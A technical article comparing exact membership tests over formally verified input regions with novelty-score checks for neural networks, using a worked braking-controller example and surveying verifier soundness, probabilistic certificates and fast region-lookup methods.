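# Exact membership tests for certified input regions and statistical novelty scores

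## Two runtime checks and an example that separates them

A runtime check for a neural network determines, for each input the system receives in use, whether to let the network act. An exact membership test checks whether the input lies in a region where someone has already proved that the network behaves correctly. Another kind of check computes a novelty score, a number meant to grow as the input looks less like the training data, and rejects the input when the score passes a threshold. Both checks occupy the same place in the system and give a yes or a no, but the novelty check can accept an input outside the proven regions or reject one inside them, so it can't replace the membership test. A controller with two inputs and three training points is enough to show both kinds of disagreement.

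### Networks, proofs and fallbacks

A trained network is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$: $n$ numbers go in (distances, speeds, pixel values) and $m$ numbers come out. A property is the requirement that the output must meet for a given input, for example "commands braking". Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, set up the verification problem with a precondition, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. With a region $R$ as the precondition and a property $\psi$ as the postcondition, the claim to prove is

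$$\forall x\in R:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim. It usually searches $R$ for a counterexample, an $x$ at which $\psi(f(x))$ fails. If it can show that none exists, the claim holds. The search can also run out of time without settling the claim. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rules of the yearly contest between these programs: ten points for a correct proof, ten for a valid counterexample, zero for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The large penalty makes sense because a timeout leaves only one region uncertified, whereas a false proof invalidates the guarantee. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property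 as true. An incomplete verifier can therefore leave a region unproved even though the property holds there.

Testing is much easier than proof, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to steer through a simple two-dimensional world without hitting anything, and picked the five best. They recorded no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier then found inputs for each of the five on which the agent could steer into a wall.

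When a proof succeeds, the region becomes a certified region. It may be a box, a polytope (a shape with flat faces) or a norm ball (all points within a fixed distance of a centre). The certified set $C$ is the union of all regions certified for one network, and the membership test checks whether the current input lies in $C$.

When a check rejects an input, a trusted component or action called the fallback takes over. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a programmer who has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The fast program runs first, and a single pass checks that its output is sorted. If the output is not sorted, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller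 and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states where the secondary one could still keep it stable.

Sha's sorting check inspects the output, while the membership test and the simplest novelty scores inspect the input. Whichever check a system uses, the inputs that reach the network form the accepted set $A$, and a false acceptance is an input in $A$ on which the property fails.

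These parts come from separate research communities. Proofs over regions came from formal methods. In *Reluplex*, for instance, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Monitors with fallbacks came from dependability engineering. In machine learning, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) related unfamiliar inputs to unreliable outputs in oil pipeline monitoring. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether a program can detect that an example is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The split persists even within runtime monitoring, where work on operating conditions and work on OOD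 inputs have "largely evolved in isolation", according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026).

### A braking controller with two certified boxes

The following controller is an invention, with numbers small enough to check by hand. It takes the distance $d$ to an obstacle in metres and the vehicle's speed $v$ in metres per second, and it outputs a command. The property is that it commands braking. A verifier has proved the property on two boxes:

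$$R_1=[0,20]\times[10,30],\qquad R_2=[20,60]\times[20,30].$$

The proofs cover obstacles within 20 metres at speeds from 10 to 30 m/s, and obstacles 20 to 60 metres away at speeds from 20 to 30 m/s. The membership test for $C=R_1\cup R_2$ returns yes if $0\le d\le 20$ and $10\le v\le 30$, or if $20\le d\le 60$ and $20\le v\le 30$. It takes at most eight comparisons.

For the novelty score, take the three training points $t_1=(10,20)$, $t_2=(30,25)$ and $t_3=(22,18)$. The score of an input is its ordinary straight-line distance to the nearest of them,

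$$s(x)=\min_i\lVert x-t_i\rVert,$$

and the threshold is $\tau=3$, so the check rejects any input that scores above 3. (Scores in real use are more elaborate than this.) On a plot of speed against distance, the accepted set consists of three discs of radius 3.

For the input $(12,21)$, the distance to $t_1$ is $\sqrt{(12-10)^2+(21-20)^2}=\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The other two training points are much farther away, so the score is 2.24. The same calculation gives the following results for all four inputs.

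| Input $(d,v)$ | In $R_1$? | In $R_2$? | To $(10,20)$ | To $(30,25)$ | To $(22,18)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12,21)$ | yes | no, $12<20$ | $\sqrt{5}\approx2.24$ | $\sqrt{340}\approx18.44$ | $\sqrt{109}\approx10.44$ | 2.24 |
| $(55,28)$ | no, $55>20$ | yes | $\sqrt{2089}\approx45.71$ | $\sqrt{634}\approx25.18$ | $\sqrt{1189}\approx34.48$ | 25.18 |
| $(23,17)$ | no, $23>20$ | no, $17<20$ | $\sqrt{178}\approx13.34$ | $\sqrt{113}\approx10.63$ | $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ | 1.41 |
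| $(50,5)$ | no, $50>20$ | no, $5<20$ | $\sqrt{1825}\approx42.72$ | $\sqrt{800}\approx28.28$ | $\sqrt{953}\approx30.87$ | 28.28 |

Sorted by what each check does with them, the four inputs fill the four cells of a two-by-two table:

| | Score at most 3 (accept) | Score above 3 (reject) |
|---|---|---|
| **In $C$ (accept)** | $(12,21)$ | $(55,28)$ |
| **Not in $C$ (reject)** | $(23,17)$ | $(50,5)$ |

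The checks agree on $(12,21)$, which has a proof and a close neighbour in the data, and on $(50,5)$, which has neither.

### Where the two checks disagree

At $(55,28)$ the vehicle is 55 metres from the obstacle and travelling at about 100 km/h. The proof for $R_2$ covers this input, so the network will correctly brake. The score check still rejects the input because the nearest training point is 25 away, and the fallback takes over. This need not hurt anyone if the fallback is good, but it reduces availability, which is the system's readiness to deliver correct service.

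Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe the same loss for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brightened a set of test photographs step by step. At the second level, the classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13 percentage points but was still above 80%. The photographs at that level look different from the originals and could be called OOD, but a detector that rejected them all would discard at least four right answers for every wrong one.

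The input $(23,17)$ is more worrying. It lies one metre and one metre per second from a training point, so the score check accepts it, but no proof covers it. The network may still behave correctly there. The verifier may have run out of time on that part of the input space, found a counterexample elsewhere in a box that included this point, or never been run there. The system acts on the network's command even though nobody knows whether $(23,17)$ is a false acceptance.

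Real networks do fail on inputs of this kind. Guérin and colleagues use the term "in-distribution errors" for inputs that resemble the training data but that the network still gets wrong. Even a perfect OOD detector accepts them, since they are not OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector whose developers tuned it for the best overall result and produced a model that had never learned one particular sign.

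No threshold fixes the braking example. Raising $\tau$ to 25.2 admits $(55,28)$, but it still admits $(23,17)$ and lets in many more inputs without a proof, such as $(40,10)$, which scores about 18. Lowering $\tau$ to 1.4 rejects $(23,17)$ but also rejects $(12,21)$, which has a proof. The training point $(22,18)$ has no proof because it lies outside both boxes: its distance is too large for $R_1$ and its speed is too low for $R_2$. Its score is zero, so any threshold that accepts any input accepts this one.

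Tuning cannot help because the formula for $s$ does not include $f$. If the controller were replaced with one that never brakes, all four scores would stay the same, but the claims for $R_1$ and $R_2$ would become false. Many practical scores do use the network's internal values and would probably change after such a swap, but that change would not show whether the vehicle brakes. The score also depends on choices unrelated to the controller, such as the unit of speed. If it measured speed in km/h, $(12,21)$ would lie 4.12 from its nearest neighbour and the check would reject it. Converting the boxes to km/h does not change any of the membership test's answers.

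The checks also differ in what an engineer must do to get a rejected input accepted. Bringing $(23,17)$ into $C$ requires running the verifier on a new box, say $[20,25]\times[15,20]$, and the proof has to succeed. The engineer can get $(55,28)$ past the score check by adding a data point such as $(54,27)$ to the list of neighbours, without changing the network.

On the plot, $C$ has an area of 800 and $A$ an area of about 85, of which roughly 22 lies outside $C$. These figures depend entirely on the invented numbers, and area is a poor guide to practice because a vehicle spends far more time at some combinations of speed and distance than at others. Coverage, the share of inputs met in operation that lie in $C$, matters more for the exact test. If coverage is low, the test sends nearly all inputs to the fallback, however good the proofs are.

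Working systems use the exact test. Corsi and colleagues divide the input space offline into parts with a proof and parts without. At every step, their program looks up which part contains the current input. If that part has no proof, the program calls the fallback, a slower program that checks the agent's action and replaces it if necessary. In the two-dimensional world, the parts without a proof came to about 60,000 separate regions on average. Searching the list was slow enough to risk using up the time the method was supposed to save, so they had to merge regions to shorten it.

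Large networks raise a more basic difficulty, because there may be no certified regions to look up. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) judge that every existing verifier can handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model, a very large pretrained network that interprets images and instructions for robots. A novelty score needs data but no proof, so it is the obvious alternative. An engineer choosing between the two checks therefore has to know when both the proofs and the lookup for the exact test are feasible, and what the safety argument loses when a score replaces that test.

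## What a yes from an exact membership test proves

The safety argument behind the exact test has three premises:

1. The property holds for every input in $C$.
2. The test returns yes only for inputs in $C$.
3. The network now running is the one the verifier analysed, and the input just tested is the one the network receives.

If all three premises are true and the test returns yes, the network's output for the current input meets the property, no matter how rare the input is or whether it resembles the training data. But any of the premises can be false, and then a yes doesn't prove that the output meets the property.

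### How each premise can fail

Verifiers are large programs, and some have reported proofs of false claims. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers around them. They kept only the points that strong automated attacks could not find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. Three well-known verifiers reported proofs for regions containing these counterexamples, so those proofs were wrong. Two of the verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each made this error on all nine such regions for one network.

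The cause was a bug in a library that both tools use. The library treated every pooling layer, which averages small windows of an image, as if it shifted the window by exactly the window's width. Running both tools as a cross-check would not have caught the bug, because they shared the faulty code. The developers have since fixed it.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, solved 3,164 instances and had one incorrect result. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 incorrect results. These incorrect results include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they aren't counts of false proofs. In the longer term, the organisers want each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

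The second premise fails when the lookup is wrong. Suppose an engineer speeds up the braking controller's test by replacing its two boxes with the smallest box that contains both, $[0,60]\times[10,30]$, so that the test needs four comparisons instead of eight. The new box has an area of 1,200, but $C$ has an area of 800. The test now accepts $(23,17)$, which neither proof covers, even though both proofs are still correct.

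The third premise can fail if someone retrains the network but keeps the old list of regions. It can also fail if the test and the network read the sensor at slightly different times. For example, the input $(12,10.2)$ lies in $R_1$, but if the speed drops to 9.9 m/s before the network takes its reading, the network acts on an input outside $C$. Reading the sensor once and giving the same stored numbers to both the test and the network prevents this mismatch.

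A subtler failure comes from the computer that runs the network. Most proofs concern a function on real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic, in which even the order of additions can change a sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this by building networks with a hidden switch that responds to features of the computing environment, such as the order or precision of operations, and can change the network's behaviour arbitrarily. None of the verifiers tested detected the switch. An attacker would have a motive to build such a network if a company used a verifier to decide whether to accept an outsider's network, a hypothetical case described in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).

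A proof about the deployed program would have to cover every output the environment could produce. If $r(x)$ is the set of those outputs for input $x$, the claim becomes

$$\forall x\in R\ \ \forall z\in r(x):\ \psi(z).$$

*No Soundness in the Real World* reports no known verifier that proves this for environments where the order of operations varies randomly. It suggests fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known bound on rounding error, as a possible solution.

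Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion concerns only the numbers the network receives. If the sensor reports 12 metres and the obstacle is really 5 metres away, the proof covers the network's response to 12. To cover the sensor's error as well, the proof must hold for a neighbourhood of the reading. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) analyses this problem for an attacker who slightly alters an input before a classifier receives it. The certified region must surround the altered input and contain the original. For example, if the attacker can insert words into a text, the region must contain the texts that result from deleting words from the altered text.

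### The argument needs soundness only

A membership test is sound if it never returns a wrong yes, and complete if it never returns a wrong no. Let $A$ be the accepted set and let $P=\{x:\psi(f(x))\}$ be the set of all inputs on which the property holds, whether or not anyone has proved it. The first two premises then amount to

$$A\subseteq C\subseteq P.$$

The left-hand inclusion means that the test is sound, and the right-hand one holds because the verifier is sound. An exact test is also complete, so $A=C$. Safety requires only that every accepted input lie in $P$, which remains true if $A$ is smaller than $C$.

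So a test for any set inside $C$ also works. In the braking example, the box $[0,60]\times[20,30]$ lies entirely within $R_1\cup R_2$, although neither $R_1$ nor $R_2$ contains all of it. Testing for it takes four comparisons, as with the faulty box above, but now every yes is backed by a proof. The smaller test rejects a quarter of the certified area. For example, the input $(12,15)$ lies in $R_1$ but fails the test and goes to the fallback.

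*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) applies the same rule to a navigation controller, where labelling part of a safe area unsafe is acceptable but the reverse would compromise safety. The designer can therefore simplify the shapes of the regions labelled safe for speed, as long as this only shrinks them.

### Exact and certified are different things

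A novelty score with a threshold also defines a set,

$$S_\tau=\{x: s(x)\le\tau\},$$

and deciding whether an input belongs to it is exact too. For the braking controller, $S_3$ consists of the three discs around the training points, and the check is never wrong about which inputs lie in them. What it lacks is a proof that the network brakes everywhere in those discs.

The disc around $(10,20)$ covers distances from 7 to 13 metres and speeds from 17 to 23 m/s, all inside $R_1$. The disc around $(30,25)$ lies entirely inside $R_2$. Only the disc around $(22,18)$ extends beyond $C$. If an engineer deletes $(22,18)$ from the list of training points, the novelty check becomes a sound membership test for a subset of $C$, with the same formula and threshold.

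Whether a set comes from data is thus a separate question from whether anyone has proved the property on it. A set is explicit if someone specified its boundary directly, and learned if the boundary comes from fitting a model to data. This gives four combinations:

| | Property proved on the whole set | Property not proved |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit set** | The boxes $R_1\cup R_2$ | The enclosing box $[0,60]\times[10,30]$ |
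| **Learned set** | The discs around $(10,20)$ and $(30,25)$ | All three discs |

Proofs over learned sets also exist for real networks. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that reads camera images and suggests where the car should go next. They enclosed the internal values it produced on the training data in a polytope and proved that, for values inside it, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. The proof depends on a runtime monitor that warns when the values leave the polytope. It also relies on a second trained network to recognise right bends, so a mistake by that network can leave a relevant image out of the proof.

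A program can report a proof for an explicit set even when the proof is invalid. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found certified balls that rounding errors had made slightly too large and that contained inputs for which the classifier's output changed.

### Regions certified with high probability

Some methods produce explicit boxes but support them with statistical evidence. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) draw 3,500 random points from a box and run the network on each. If the property holds at every point, they list the box as safe, and if it fails at every point, they list it as unsafe. If the results are mixed, they cut the box in half and test each half the same way, down to a minimum size.

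The guarantee comes from a short calculation. Suppose the property fails on more than 0.5% of a box. Each random point misses the bad part with a probability below 0.995, so the probability that all 3,500 miss it is below

$$0.995^{3500}\approx 2.4\times10^{-8}.$$

For a list of 10,000 boxes, the chance of including even one where the property fails on more than 0.5% of the box is below 0.00024. Marzari and colleagues can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that the property fails on at most 0.5% of each listed box.

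The membership test is still exact for these boxes, but the first premise is now that the property holds on *nearly all* of each box, so a yes no longer implies that it holds for the current input. A yes also doesn't mean that the current input is safe with a probability of 99.5%, because that figure applies to points drawn uniformly from the box, and a vehicle's actual speeds and distances aren't distributed that way.

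In the braking example, $R_1$ has an area of 400, and 0.5% of that is 2. The bad part could be the strip of speeds between 10 and 10.1 m/s, at every distance up to 20 metres. A vehicle that approaches obstacles at 10.05 m/s would be in that strip every time. A test of 3,500 random points has about an even chance of missing a smaller bad part that fills 0.02% of the box.

Jin and colleagues describe methods with a different statistical guarantee. Each method returns a ball, and with high probability the classifier's answer is the same everywhere in the ball. If the method has not failed on that ball, the guarantee holds for every point in it, whereas a box from Marzari and colleagues may contain bad points even when their method works as intended.

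Zargarbashi and colleagues bound only an average over future inputs. They replace a certificate that takes a lot of computation with a learned rule that takes little, and tune the rule on sample data. The rule may approve an input whose classification an attacker has changed, but the expected share of all inputs for which this happens stays below a chosen limit. In an experiment on photographs, they set the limit at 5%, and the rule approved 56% of the photographs. Since the 5% is a share of all photographs, up to about 9% of the approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each class or group, so the errors could all fall on one kind of picture.

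### A constant label can be the wrong label

For image classifiers, the property usually certified is that the classifier assigns the same label to every input in a small ball around an example. A proof of this can be correct even if the label is wrong.

One reason is that the classifier may already be wrong at the centre of the ball. Many certificates show only that $f(x')=f(x)$ for every $x'$ in the ball, not that $f(x)$ is the true label. Randomized smoothing, for example, certifies a classifier by running it on many noisy copies of an image. In a test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, it certified 70.06% of the photographs, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled. So about a fifth of the certified photographs had a stable but wrong label.

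The true label can also change inside the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, it would keep the original, correct label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 test images by hand within that limit so that each looked like a different digit. The classifier agreed with human judges on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was still valid, because it guaranteed only that the classifier would keep labelling a 3 as "3" within that limit, even if the edits turned it into a 5.

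In both cases all three premises can hold. The problem is that the certified property only requires the label to be constant, while the safety case needs it to be correct. The safety case therefore needs a further premise, that the certified label is the true one for every input in the region. A smaller ball makes this premise easier to believe, but no general rule gives the right size. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure under which images with the same true label are always closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone with such a measure could classify every image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

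The braking controller does not have this problem because its property specifies the required output. An engineer still has to check that braking is the right command everywhere in $R_1$ and $R_2$, but can do so because the controller has just two inputs, both with a physical meaning.

### What a no means

A no from the exact test means that nobody has a proof for the current input, which may still be safe.

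Failed proofs are common even for tiny networks, here with inputs of at most 75 numbers. Zhou and colleagues also gave the verifiers regions without a planted counterexample, in which strong attacks had found no failure. With its usual search method and a limit of 100 seconds per region, α,β-CROWN proved 45% of these regions for networks with one convolutional layer (a standard image-processing layer) and 17.5% for networks with three. A membership test built on those proofs would reject every input in the remaining regions, even though most of those regions may contain no failures.

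The test gives the same no to every input it rejects, but how often a rejected input is actually unsafe varies greatly between networks. The results of Marzari and colleagues allow a rough estimate, assuming their boxes are wholly safe. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, the boxes cover 97.47% of the input domain examined, and the safe share is 99.25% as estimated from a million random samples, so about 70% of the area outside the boxes is safe too. For a small two-input network, the boxes cover 43.69% and an exact count gives a safe share of 44.46%, so only about 1.4% of the area outside is safe.

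This is still enough reason to use the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a design in which a verified safe controller takes over when continued use of the learned one "can no longer be justified". A no establishes only that this justification is missing, which does not imply a hazard. A system that needs to recognise dangerous inputs, for instance to decide how urgently to warn a driver, has to keep a separate list of regions where the property is known to fail. Marzari and colleagues' method produces a statistical version of this unsafe list. An input such as $(23,17)$ could be missing from both the certified list and the unsafe list.

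## The cost of testing membership in one region and in many

A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step to read the sensors, test membership, run the network and, if the input is outside the certified set, run the fallback. Testing a single region usually takes a tiny fraction of that time. Testing takes longer when a region is described in an awkward form, or when the certified set has many thousands of regions and the program searches them one by one. Both problems have good solutions in low dimensions. Certifying the regions takes more computation than testing membership, but it happens before the system runs.

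### One region

For an input $x$ made of $n$ numbers, the test and its cost depend on the shape.

| Shape | Condition for a yes | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Box | $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$ for every $i$ | $2n$ comparisons |
| Ball with centre $c$, radius $r$ | $\sum_i (x_i-c_i)^2\le r^2$ | order $n$ |
| Ellipsoid | $(x-c)^{\top}Q(x-c)\le 1$ | order $n^2$ |
| Polytope given by $m$ inequalities | $a_j\cdot x\le b_j$ for every $j$ | order $mn$ |
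| Convex hull of $k$ points | suitable weights exist | linear program, $k$ unknowns |
| Zonotope with $p$ generators | suitable multiples exist | linear program, $p$ unknowns |

The ball test compares squared distances, so it needs no square root. An ellipsoid is a stretched and tilted ball. The matrix $Q$ describes the stretching and tilting with $n^2$ numbers, and multiplying a vector by it takes $n^2$ multiplications. Without the tilt, all but $n$ of those numbers are zero, and the test takes only order $n$ operations. For a polytope, the program can stop at the first inequality that fails, so rejecting a point often takes less computation than accepting one.

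The last two shapes offer no formula into which the program can insert $x$. The convex hull of the points $v_1,\dots,v_k$ contains all their weighted averages, so $x$ lies in it if there are weights with

$$\lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i=1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i v_i=x.$$

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ plus any multiple between $-1$ and $1$ of each of $p$ fixed vectors $g_1,\dots,g_p$, its generators. The input lies in it if there are multiples with

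$$x=c+\sum_{j=1}^p\xi_j g_j,\qquad -1\le\xi_j\le 1.$$

Each of these is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

The triangle with corners $(0,10)$, $(20,10)$ and $(20,30)$ lies inside the braking controller's box $R_1$. The weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 produce the input $(12,15)$, so it is in the triangle. For $(5,21)$ the equations give 0.75, $-0.3$ and 0.55, so this input is outside because one weight is negative. The equations have only one solution for a triangle. With more corners, many sets of weights can produce the same point, and a solver has to search for a set with no negative weights.

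A single direction can prove a no. At the three corners, speed minus distance equals 10, $-10$ and 10, so it is at most 10 anywhere in the triangle, but at $(5,21)$ it is 16. *Dense Subset Sum in Multi-Dimension* (2026) uses this idea for zonotopes centred at the origin. A point $x$ lies outside such a zonotope exactly when some direction $y$ satisfies

$$x\cdot y>\sum_{j=1}^p |g_j\cdot y|,$$

because the right-hand side is the largest value that any point of the zonotope reaches in that direction. Written out without absolute values, the search for $y$ has $2^p$ constraints, one for each combination of signs. The algorithm doesn't list them, since computing the sum for one candidate $y$ is enough to find a violated constraint. Its running time is of order $n^3p\log M$ for generators with whole-number coordinates up to $M$, so the test stays affordable as the dimension grows.

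Sensor error adds little computation to the test if the region is a list of inequalities. The test should accept only if the whole box of possible true inputs lies in the region. The designer can ensure this in advance by lowering each $b_j$ by $\sum_i|a_{ji}|e_i$, where $e_i$ is the largest error in the $i$-th number. If the braking controller's distance reading can be off by 1 metre and its speed reading by 0.5 m/s, $R_1$ shrinks to $[1,19]\times[10.5,29.5]$, and the runtime test takes as many comparisons as before.

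The same question is much harder when the set of possible inputs and the certified region are both zonotopes. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study whether one zonotope contains another. The problem is coNP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. They also prove that listing the corners is essentially the best general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logical search problems take exponential time.

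### Two descriptions of the same shape

An engineer can describe a polytope by its inequalities or by its corners, and *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) notes that which of them is shorter depends on the polytope. In 30 dimensions the difference can be enormous. The cube $-1\le x_i\le 1$ has two faces per dimension, but each of its corners is a choice of $-1$ or $1$ for every coordinate. The $\ell_1$ ball, the set where $\sum_i|x_i|\le 1$, has only two corners per dimension, but as a polytope it needs the inequality

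$$\pm x_1\pm x_2\pm\dots\pm x_{30}\le 1$$

for every choice of signs.

| Shape, $n=30$ | Inequalities | Corners | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 60 | 1,073,741,824 | 60 comparisons |
| $\ell_1$ ball | 1,073,741,824 | 60 | one sum of 30 absolute values |

A list of the cube's corners would fill about 129 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the linear program would have over a billion unknown weights. Checking every inequality that defines the $\ell_1$ ball would take around 32 billion additions and subtractions. A program can instead check that the sum of absolute values is at most 1, because this sum equals the largest of the signed sums in those inequalities, the one in which no term is negative.

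According to *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019), rewriting a zonotope as inequalities takes exponential time in the worst case. A zonotope with 60 generators in 30 dimensions can have $2\binom{60}{29}\approx 2.3\times10^{17}$ faces, while the linear program that tests membership in it has 60 unknowns. An engineer who receives certified zonotopes from a verifier should therefore keep them in generator form.

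### Many boxes

The simplest test for a union of $N$ regions checks each region in turn. For 1,000 boxes in six dimensions, this takes at most 12,000 comparisons, a negligible amount of work for a modern processor. But Corsi and colleagues found that checking a list of about 60,000 regions was too slow.

A grid avoids the scan. In the braking example, the edges of the two boxes lie at distances 0, 20 and 60 and at speeds 10, 20 and 30. They divide the plane into four cells, and a small table records which cells lie in $C$:

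| | Distance 0 to 20 | Distance 20 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed 20 to 30** | yes | yes |
| **Speed 10 to 20** | yes | no |

For the input $(23,17)$, the program finds the right column and row by binary search, then reads "no" from the table. Binary search halves the list of edges with each comparison. A thousand boxes have at most 2,000 edges per axis, so 11 comparisons per axis are enough. The problem is the table's size. It can have almost 4 million cells in two dimensions, which is manageable, but about $6\times10^{19}$ in six, which is more than any computer can hold.

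One way to avoid this is to store a row of $N$ bits for every interval on every axis, with a 1 for each box that spans the interval. The program looks up the row for the input's interval on each axis and keeps only the positions that hold a 1 in every row. These positions mark the boxes that contain the input. For 1,000 boxes in six dimensions, the rows take about 1.5 megabytes, and a processor that handles 64 bits at a time combines them in 80 steps. The work still grows in proportion to $N$, but the processor can test 64 boxes in the time it takes to test one.

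When the boxes come from repeated cuts, searching a tree can take fewer comparisons than checking each box in turn. *A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis* (2025) describes a program that approximates slow simulations with a different formula in each of $R$ boxes. To find the right box, the program starts at the root of a binary tree and compares one coordinate with one threshold at each level. The number of comparisons is at most the height of the tree, which can be of order $\log R$ instead of $R$. Marzari and colleagues produce their boxes by halving larger ones, so a record of the cuts forms such a tree. They allowed at most 18 cuts in a row, so a lookup would take at most 18 comparisons, however many boxes the method listed.

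Lookup time is seldom the obstacle in high dimensions. Cutting each axis into 16 parts takes four levels of the tree per dimension. With six inputs, a lookup takes 24 comparisons among up to 16.8 million cells. With 30 inputs, it takes only 120 comparisons, which a program could do in under a microsecond. But the tree can then have $2^{120}\approx1.3\times10^{36}$ cells, which is too many to store or to prove the property on.

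### Many polytopes

When the regions are polytopes with slanted faces, comparing one coordinate at a time no longer separates them. Control engineers encountered this problem in explicit model predictive control. Ordinary model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan several actions, carries out the first, then plans again. Solving the problem takes a varying amount of time and can take longer than the time available. For a linear system with linear limits and a quadratic cost, an engineer can instead solve the problem for all states in advance. The solution divides the states into polytopes, each with its own linear formula for the action. At runtime the controller finds the polytope that contains the current state and applies its formula.

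Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad (2002), in *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree*, build a tree for this search from the polytopes' faces. Each node holds one flat boundary $a\cdot x=b$, and the program goes left or right according to the sign of $a\cdot x-b$. When it builds the tree, the algorithm picks a boundary that leaves as few different formulas as possible on the side that has more of them.

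A boundary that separates some polytopes may cut through others, which then appear on both sides, so it rarely halves the list. If it always leaves at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the regions on either side, the depth $D$ for $N$ regions follows from $N\alpha^D=1$:

$$D=\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

For 213 regions, the depth is 8 levels if each level halves the number of remaining regions and 14 if two thirds remain each time. In both cases, the depth grows only logarithmically with the number of regions.

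Tøndel and colleagues tested the tree on a controller with 213 regions, where it cut the worst-case lookup from 20,668 arithmetic operations with a scan to 116. For a traction controller with five state variables, the worst case fell from 68,834 operations to 156. The tree also needed less storage than the plain list of polytopes, because neighbouring polytopes share faces and the tree stores each face only once. Building the tree on a 1 GHz Pentium III took under a minute in the smaller case and under four minutes in the larger.

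Tøndel and Johansen (2002), in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, call the dramatic increase in the number of regions the main drawback of the approach. Bayat, Johansen and Jalali (2011), in *Flexible Piecewise Function Evaluation Methods With Application to Explicit Model Predictive Control*, modified the search tree for problems where building it takes too much computation or storing it takes too much memory. Some controllers produce several overlapping sets of polytopes that a program would have to search separately. *Efficient evaluation of mp-MIQP solutions using lifting* (2013) merges them into one set without overlaps by adding a dimension, so that a single tree is enough, and reports lookups up to ten times faster.

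Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, compute a controller that steers a spacecraft towards a target from up to 2 kilometres away. The spacecraft's state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. When the controller plans 51 steps ahead, the solution has 131,131 polytopes. The search tree is at most 21 levels deep, while a perfectly balanced tree over that many regions would need 18. Finding the region and computing the action takes 291 arithmetic operations, or less than 300 nanoseconds on a desktop computer. Checking the polytopes one by one would take about 1.6 million operations to reach the last one, even if every earlier polytope were rejected at its first inequality. The table takes up 10.5 megabytes, which is small enough for the flight computer of a small satellite, and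 took about 12 minutes to build.

A certified set of polytopes can use the same kind of tree, with "yes" or "no" at the leaves in place of formulas. The program can then stop dividing a branch as soon as everything left in it has the same answer. The search always ends at some leaf, even if the input lies outside every stored polytope. Silva and Silvestre assume that their table covers every state the spacecraft can reach, but a membership test can't assume this because it has to detect inputs that lie outside. The simplest safeguard is to check all the inequalities of the polytope at the leaf before returning "yes", so that an error in the tree can cause a wrong "no" but never a wrong "yes". For 20 inequalities in six dimensions, this check adds roughly 240 operations.

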